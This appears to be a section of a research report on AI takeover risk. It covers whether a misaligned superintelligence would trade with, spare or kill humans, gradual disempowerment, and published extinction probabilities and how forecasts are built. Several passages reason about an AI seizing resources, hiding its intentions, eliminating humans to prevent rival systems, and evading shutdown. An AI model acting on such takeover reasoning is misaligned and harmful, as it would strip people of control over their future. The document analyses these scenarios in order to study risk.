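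Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference to an AI that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing and had nothing to gain from trade. They think only an extremely powerful AI would fit that description, and that some superintelligences might not. Giving AIs rights is most promising for the period before superintelligence. It also isn't part of the scenario where no one works on safety, because the law would have to change first.

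### What happened to the horses

Trade can prevent conflict only while humans have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty needs an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty anyway, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its computers so that it could use its own computing power to find primes.

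Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the less productive trading partner can earn enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after the invention of the car, yet their numbers collapsed. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares says that the remaining horses survive because some people enjoy having them around. He expects a sufficiently capable AI to stop trading with us once it can turn our atoms into a better trading partner.

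Suppose a person's repairs save an AI 10 units of computing a day, but the land and energy that keep the person alive could run machines that produce 12 units. The AI benefits from the repairs, but it would gain more by replacing the person with machines. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that chips will be scarcer than energy, since people don't need AI chips to live. That might protect us for a while, but an AI with enough time could use our land and energy to make more chips.

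Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful, even about an AI that doesn't care about people and has no rivals. If it takes everything people produce, it may get 100 units once and nothing afterwards, whereas if it takes half, it gets 50 every year and has more in total by the third year. A patient AI would therefore tax people, as a sensible dictator would. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome would happen only if people can't punish the AI, they can't escape to a rival AI, and the AI is short-sighted.

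Thompson's AI spares people because it wants what they produce. These conditions leave out the case where machines could produce more with the same resources. The AI's patience would then be a reason to replace us, just as a farmer with a long-term interest in the farm had more reason to replace horses with a tractor. Even if Thompson is right, people would live under a dictator they couldn't remove, so they would have lost control of their future.

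Unlike horses, people own property. Someone whose labour was worthless could still live by renting out land, as long as the AI respected property rights. But the AI would have to keep respecting them after it no longer needed anything from the owners, and it could break that promise too.

### The price of sparing humanity

A superintelligence that had no use for people might still spare them if it cared about them slightly, since it would give up almost nothing, by Ryan Greenblatt's estimate. In a comment on Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano similarly guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. The main drawback of sparing us would be delay. An AI that developed as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would slow it down by closer to a month than a year.

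By comparison, a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on many other things they care about only slightly. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50% and objected to the idea that it was near 99%.

Soares argues that an AI that doesn't care about people at all would have no reason to choose between mining asteroids and harvesting the Earth, because it could do both. If it surrounded the sun to collect energy, the Earth would freeze. People might also build a second superintelligence, and Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill them than to watch them forever.

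This last point could raise the price considerably. Suppose that sparing people leaves a one in a million chance that they build a rival which takes half of everything. The expected loss is

0.000001 × 0.5 = 0.0000005,

or 500 billionths of the AI's resources. Christiano thinks a very powerful AI could guard against us for far less, and another commenter argued that it could afford several superintelligent police officers for every human being. They are probably right about an AI that is already secure, but an AI in the middle of a takeover might not be able to spare the guards.

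In *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a new superintelligence would urgently want to stop people from creating competitors, and that a group of superintelligences would want to keep newcomers out for the same reason. This gives an AI a strong motive to take away our ability to build AI, but it doesn't show that the AI would have to kill us.

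Whether humans could coexist with a misaligned AI depends mainly on whether it would care about us even slightly. Soares thinks making it care that much is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. An AI might also care about something *like* humans and replace us with a version it preferred, much as people who restore a landscape alter it to suit their taste. Christiano replies that preferences form in messy ways, so an AI that came from our civilisation could easily end up with some concern for it. That seems plausible for models that learn from human writing, but where the AI has so little at stake, a slight dislike of people would matter as much as a slight fondness.

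Christiano's other reasons for expecting deaths don't depend on AIs being indifferent to people. If several AIs were at war, one that paused for a few days to protect people could lose a large share of everything to its rivals. A weak AI might kill people to carry out a threat. Soares expects one AI to win too quickly for a long struggle over resources.

Christiano's argument is a good reason to doubt that a takeover would almost certainly lead to extinction. It is a much weaker reason to think a takeover is unlikely, since an AI could spare everyone and still make all the decisions.

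### Losing influence without a fight

People could also lose control even if no AI attacks, threatens or deceives anyone. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, companies and states will have less reason to serve people.

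The process could begin with ordinary business decisions. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers does better than one that waits for a manager, so its competitors follow. Wages fall, and the state comes to depend more on taxes from AI companies than from workers. Politicians then listen more to the AI companies, which use their influence to remove the rules that kept people in charge. Some governments that rely on oil revenue already neglect citizens whose work they don't need.

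Property rights for AIs might speed this up. Suppose AIs own 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 20% a year while everyone else's grows by 3%. After about 30 years, they would legally own half of the world's wealth.

People might notice and object. They could tax AI and share the proceeds, or reserve certain decisions for humans, and well-designed AI advisers could help them see what was happening. But they would have to act while their votes and money still counted, and a country that limited AI in these ways might fall behind one that didn't. Ordinary commercial safety work wouldn't help, because the systems would be doing what their buyers wanted.

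Gradual disempowerment doesn't require an AI that plots against us or wants power. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would choose a hundred-year plan when a faster one was available. That is a good objection to stories in which an AI slowly plots our decline, but it doesn't apply to gradual disempowerment.

This outcome doesn't fit three of the five senses of "hostile", since it involves neither ill will nor a seizure of power and need not end in extinction. The systems may be indifferent to people or have goals that conflict with theirs, but they could also all be doing only what their owners ask. In that case perhaps none of them is hostile, even though humanity as a whole has lost control of its future. Such cases should therefore count in a forecast of whether humanity will lose that control, but not in a forecast of whether a superintelligence will turn against us.

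## Published probabilities and what each one measures

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Hubinger was backing a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned to raise the alarm. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and Hubinger's figure spread with it.

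Hubinger's forecast of more than 10% is unusually clear about the event. Everyone has to die by about 2036, so a takeover that left survivors wouldn't count. But the post doesn't specify how much safety work it assumes, so Hubinger was presumably forecasting the world as it is, with Anthropic's own safety work included. The figure also allows for the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence by then. Hubinger thinks the risk from existing models is low, according to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026), so most of the 10% must come from future systems. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence within the decade, and that only a superintelligence could kill everyone, would agree with Hubinger only if they put the risk above 20% once one exists.

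### Other forecasts by individuals

In 2019, Rohin Shah estimated a 90% chance that things would be fine without extra intervention. This estimate covers only extinction caused by AI working against humans, so it excludes other risks such as misuse. According to AI Impacts, it was Shah's view before he gave any weight to other researchers' opinions. In a later newsletter, he gave the same 90% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, which is a broader category than extinction.

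The newsletter also gives a 70% chance of doom if AI improves in a sudden leap, though Shah was much less sure of this number. For the total risk to be 10%, Shah must have thought a leap was at most about 14% likely (10/70). Someone who agreed with Shah about everything else but thought a leap was 50% likely would put the total risk at 35% or more.

By 2023 Shah was working on safety at Google DeepMind. Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, report his view that nobody has a very strong case for expecting AI made with machine learning to be either dangerous or safe by default. This is compatible with the earlier 90%, because a person can lean towards safety without thinking the case for it is strong, but it is a reason to treat that figure as a guess.

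MIRI quotes two figures from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. One was a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years, which Hinton thought was a reasonable number to give governments. The other, from April 2024, was a risk of more than 50% "of the existential threat", with no time limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) records that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Billions of people might survive a catastrophe on that scale.

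In 2019, Paul Christiano gave figures both with and without extra effort, which is rare. He thought that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort could halve this. Expected value gives more weight to possible worlds where the future is worth more, so these figures aren't probabilities of disaster. One reader of Shah's newsletter illustrated the difference with someone falling from a 90-storey building, who will almost certainly die even though most of the expected value is in the worlds where a net happens to be waiting.

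### What the surveys asked

AI Impacts' 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the largest survey to ask about these risks. It asked 1,321 researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. The median represents a typical researcher's view, but the mean is the better figure for someone who has no idea which of the researchers to trust.

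AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the result by pointing out that three of four differently worded questions had medians of 5%, and the fourth had a median of 10%. The fourth question was about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI. That event is narrower than the one in the general question, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

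Another question in the same survey asked respondents to assume that AI can outperform humans at all tasks, and 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. That assumption is close to this report's premise of superintelligent AI, but the survey didn't specify how much safety work to assume or whom the outcome would be bad for.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links the survey to effective altruism. Critics of that movement say its focus on speculative disasters distracts from present harms such as discrimination. They could be right about priorities even if the 5% figure is accurate.

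Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models in November 2026. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Answers rose with the model's price, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. The agreement between models isn't much evidence about the risk, because they were probably repeating what people had written; 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

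For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed people at Harvard in March 2026. They asked a similar question but specified a baseline by telling people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Among 89 people who answered both before and after a talk by Soares, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The audience had chosen to hear Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the figures are weak evidence of what other people think.

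Forecasters answering the same question can still give very different probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of experts worried about AI gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while a sceptical group gave 0.12%. The sceptics were mainly "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

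### The estimates side by side

The table includes three estimates from earlier sections, by Wentworth, Cotra and Dalrymple, because their baselines are relevant here.

| Who and when | Event | Condition | Baseline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah, 2019 | Extinction by AI working against humans | None | No extra effort by people focused on the long-term future | About 10% |
| Wentworth, 2020 | Developers fail to get aligned AI | They build powerful AI | Developers do whatever seems to work | About 90% |
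| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | None | The effort Carlsmith expected | About 5% |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | The same | None | The same | Over 10% |
| Cotra, 2022 | AI takeover | Companies race ahead and the training method works | Everyday safety work and only obvious precautions | Over 50% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Not stated | Median 5% |
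| AI researchers, 2023 | "Extremely bad" outcome | AI outperforms humans at all tasks | Not stated | 38% of them gave at least 10% |
| Worried experts and sceptics, 2024 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | None | Not stated | 20% and 0.12% |
| MIRI, 2025 | Extinction | None | No aggressive policy response | Over 90% |
| Dalrymple, 2026 | Extinction | None | Existing safety methods, with no further progress | 5–8% |
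| Harvard audience, 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | No outside interference with companies | Median 40–60%, then 60–80% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Death of all humans within a decade | None | Not stated | Over 10% |

Only Wentworth and Cotra assume anything close to the commercial baseline, where developers do what sells and nobody works on preventing a takeover, and neither quite answers the question. Wentworth's 90% is the chance that AI fails to be aligned. A misaligned AI isn't necessarily hostile, so 90% is an upper limit on the chance that AI becomes hostile through misalignment. Cotra addresses takeover but gives no precise figure, and her estimate depends on assumptions about how companies train AI.

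The Harvard question rules out interference from outside a company but not the company's own safety team. MIRI's and Dalrymple's conditions also leave present safety research in place. The remaining figures combine the risk without safety work, the benefit of that work and the chance that people will do it, so two people could both give 14% while holding opposite views about whether safety work helps.

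Researchers could avoid this by asking survey respondents for two probabilities of hostile AI, one assuming the safety work they expect and one assuming none. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* already includes conditional questions, such as how likely two more large democracies are to become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid (experts said about 25%).

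### Carlsmith's six premises

Another way to get a probability is to break the disaster into steps. Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* states each step as a premise and gives it a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true. The report considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, and that can make plans and understand what gaining power would let them do. This is a lower bar than superintelligence.

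| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
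| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 5.1%.

In 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%.

The first two premises are about whether anyone will build the systems. Without them, the original figures give a risk of about 10%. That still isn't the no-effort risk, because premises 4 and 5 take into account whatever developers and governments do to prevent or contain the damage. Suppose that without such work premise 4 rises to 90% and premise 5 to 60%. The risk becomes

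0.4 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 21%.

This figure is still too low. Carlsmith's argument includes no risk from cases where premise 3 is false, because developers who can easily build safe systems will probably do so. But developers who make no effort might not do even easy safety work. Suppose there is a 30% chance in these cases that AI seeks power and does great damage, with the last two premises as before. That adds 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.95, or about 10 percentage points, for a total of 31%. The new inputs are invented, but they show why deleting the first two premises of Carlsmith's argument isn't enough to get a no-effort figure.

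### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They think there are four main ways:

- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, so AI never becomes extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
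- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying us.

They compare the four to coins that humanity tosses in turn until one lands heads, which means we survive. We are destroyed only if all four land tails. The coins needn't be independent, because the probability for each one already assumes that the earlier ones landed tails. "Destroyed" includes near-extinction and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can't make meaningful choices, but not a government by AI that leaves people free to run their own lives. The time frame is a few thousand years.

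Cappelen and colleagues calculate the risk for several hypothetical forecasters. The last column below, which isn't in their paper, leaves out the two plateaus to give the risk once extremely powerful AI exists.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Risk | Risk once the AI exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
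| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 30% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 81% |

The moderate optimist's 6% sounds reassuring, but half of that optimism is about whether extremely powerful AI will ever exist. Given that somebody builds a superintelligence, only alignment and oversight can still save us, and the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. Now suppose that nobody works on safety, and that this cuts the chance of alignment to 30% and the chance of oversight to 10%. The risk is then

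0.7 × 0.9 = 63%.

The same person could truthfully report 6%, 25% or 63%, depending on the question.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. To keep the risk below 5%, someone who gives the plateaus a combined 80% chance must still be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work. But 75% isn't extreme, and Shah was more confident than that in 2019. So the conclusion depends on whether there are good reasons to doubt that alignment or oversight will work.

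Svarc argues that the paper doesn't give good enough reasons to doubt alignment. The paper argues that companies will build AI workers that serve some people at others' expense, so AI will come into conflict with humans. Svarc replies that nation-states also pursue long-term goals that favour some people over others, but we need to know more before concluding that they will destroy humanity. The paper also appeals to instrumental convergence. Svarc replies, much as Thorstad does, that having a use for some power isn't a reason to seek ever more of it. The argument also needs the premise that, for a wide range of goals, an AI would do best by seeking power even if this destroyed humanity.

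Svarc also criticises the evidence that human feedback is a poor way to align AI. In one example, a model asks a needless question before doing a sum. Half the failures in a list that the paper cites are older than the training method they are supposed to discredit.

These are good objections to the claim that high confidence in alignment is unreasonable, but they don't show that high confidence is right, and Svarc doesn't say it is. If the moderate optimist raised the chance of alignment from 50% to 90%, the risk from a superintelligence would fall from 25% to 5%. Svarc assumes that people will have made "non-trivial efforts" at alignment beforehand, so the objections are weaker if no one works on alignment.

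### Where Caplan and Yudkowsky disagreed

Breaking an argument into premises can also show where two people disagree. In 2016 Yudkowsky listed four statements and asked which of them Bryan Caplan denied.

| Yudkowsky's statement | Caplan's answer |
|---|---|
| Intelligence can serve almost any goal, so AI isn't automatically nice | Agrees that AI isn't automatically nice, and finds the rest too full of jargon to judge |
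| An AI can harm you without hating you, and has reason to seek resources and hide its intentions | Agrees |
| AI might improve very rapidly, or get far ahead of humans | Disagrees "at least in spirit" |
| Unfriendly AI is therefore a critical problem | Disagrees |

Caplan accepted the two most famous premises, orthogonality and instrumental convergence, but still wasn't worried. He thought "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason for worry, because no creature or group is automatically nice. He thought Yudkowsky's conclusion required a stronger first premise, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found that plausible, but only because governments would build such AIs on purpose, and he thought them no scarier than the un-nice governments we already have.

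One reader objected that Caplan had agreed too quickly to the second statement, which seems to imply that people could make a dangerous AI by accident. Caplan could reply that an AI with the wrong goal would be dangerous but that nobody is likely to build one. That reply depends on what training produces, which neither of them discussed in detail.

Their disagreement about speed is easier to check. Caplan wrote that he would be grateful if self-driving cars arrived within ten years. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so he was too cautious about that, though it doesn't show that AI will surpass humans overnight. Yudkowsky made a riskier prediction. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if life were still carrying on as usual two years after an AI could pass a test of every human ability that a one-hour conversation can reveal.

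### Whether multiplying makes the risk look too small

Another of Caplan's readers gave each of Yudkowsky's four statements a 50% chance, multiplied them to get about 6%, and concluded that we probably have nothing to worry about. This method can go wrong in a way Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance and got about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

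The arithmetic is sound if each figure really assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The difficulty is that people don't raise the later figures enough. Suppose you think it equally likely that AI is naturally safe or naturally dangerous. If it is safe, each of four premises has a 10% chance of being true, and if it is dangerous, each has a 90% chance. Averaged over the two cases, each premise looks 50% likely, and multiplying gives 6%. But the correct figure is

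0.5 × 0.1⁴ + 0.5 × 0.9⁴ = 33%.

If the first premise turns out to be true, you are probably in the dangerous case, so the probability of the second premise should rise to 82%, that of the third to 89% and that of the fourth to 90%.

A list of steps also covers only one route to disaster, as Carlsmith's third premise shows. Splitting an outcome into many necessary steps tends to make it look unlikely, so a forecaster who splits survival this way can overstate the risk. Suppose survival requires that researchers find a way to align AI, that companies use it, that careless rivals don't release something worse, and that the method keeps working as AI improves. At 50% each, our chance of survival is 6% and the risk is 94%. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that there may be survival stories besides their four. Adding a fifth with a 50% chance would halve all their risk estimates.

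A detailed story often seems more likely than it is, and multiplying the probabilities of its steps may help people notice how much has to go wrong. A forecaster can guard against both overestimating and underestimating the risk by estimating it once from a list of what disaster requires and again from a list of what survival requires. If the first method puts the risk at 6% and the second at 94%, at least one of the lists needs more work.

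### Why estimates diverge

Some of the disagreement is only about definitions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from 10% to 99.9% and warns that many experts give no time frame and mean different things by "doom". It lists 46% for Christiano, who published that number in 2023 as the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future, from any cause, within ten years of building powerful AI. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

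Both groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study forecast the same event, so definitions can't explain the gap between 20% and 0.12%. They exchanged arguments for weeks, and neither moved much towards the other. But their forecasts were much closer for a broader range of harms over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or very low wellbeing. The worried group put the chance at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. So the sceptics accept that AI could do serious harm, but they mostly doubt that it will cause an existential catastrophe this century.

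People also start with different probabilities, so two people who agree about every argument can still reach very different estimates if one starts at 1% and the other at 50%. Shah thinks MIRI regards its arguments as very strong, while Christiano finds them plausible but not strong evidence. Christiano starts from the fact that developers will try to build AI that does what they want, and asks whether the arguments are strong enough to outweigh it.

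Many people's estimates also change easily. At the Harvard event, Kestin and Soares found that people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points in about an hour, and none lowered them. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Surveys of the public probably include many first impressions that a single talk could change this much.

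People copy each other's estimates. Shah's 90% was a view before deferring to anyone, but many people publish figures without saying whether they deferred to others. If a hundred people say 10% because they have heard that experts say 10%, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the experts' estimates.

### Whether a credence means anything without a track record

We can check a weather forecaster by counting how often it rains on the days with a 10% forecast. Nobody can do this for human extinction, and survival tells us surprisingly little. Suppose one forecaster says there is a 10% chance of extinction each decade and another says 0.1%, and we trust them equally. If we survive the decade, our trust in the first should fall only from 50% to

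0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999) = 47%.

A credence still has implications for how a person should act and what else they should believe. Someone who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe should be willing to give up much more to avoid it than someone who gives 0.12%. Someone who gives a 5% chance of catastrophe overall, a 50% chance of superintelligence, and a 40% chance of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives is inconsistent, because the last two figures imply at least a 20% chance of catastrophe. These checks can expose inconsistent estimates, but an estimate can pass them and still be wrong.

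The superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* had a record of accurate short-term forecasts on easier questions, which is some evidence of good judgement. But accuracy in politics or economics may not carry over to AI. Kestin and Soares note that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad over a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021.

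Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a more worried group, three-quarters of whom gave over a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecasts for tests of AI research ability in 2025 were mostly accurate. This is a reason to take their views on how fast AI will improve seriously, but a much weaker reason to trust their views on what a superintelligence would want, since they could predict test scores without considering that question.

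A better test would be a question that the two sides answer differently and that events will settle soon. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its worried and sceptical groups to find such questions. One of the best was whether, by 2030, an independent evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down. The groups expected the answer to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between them by only about one point.
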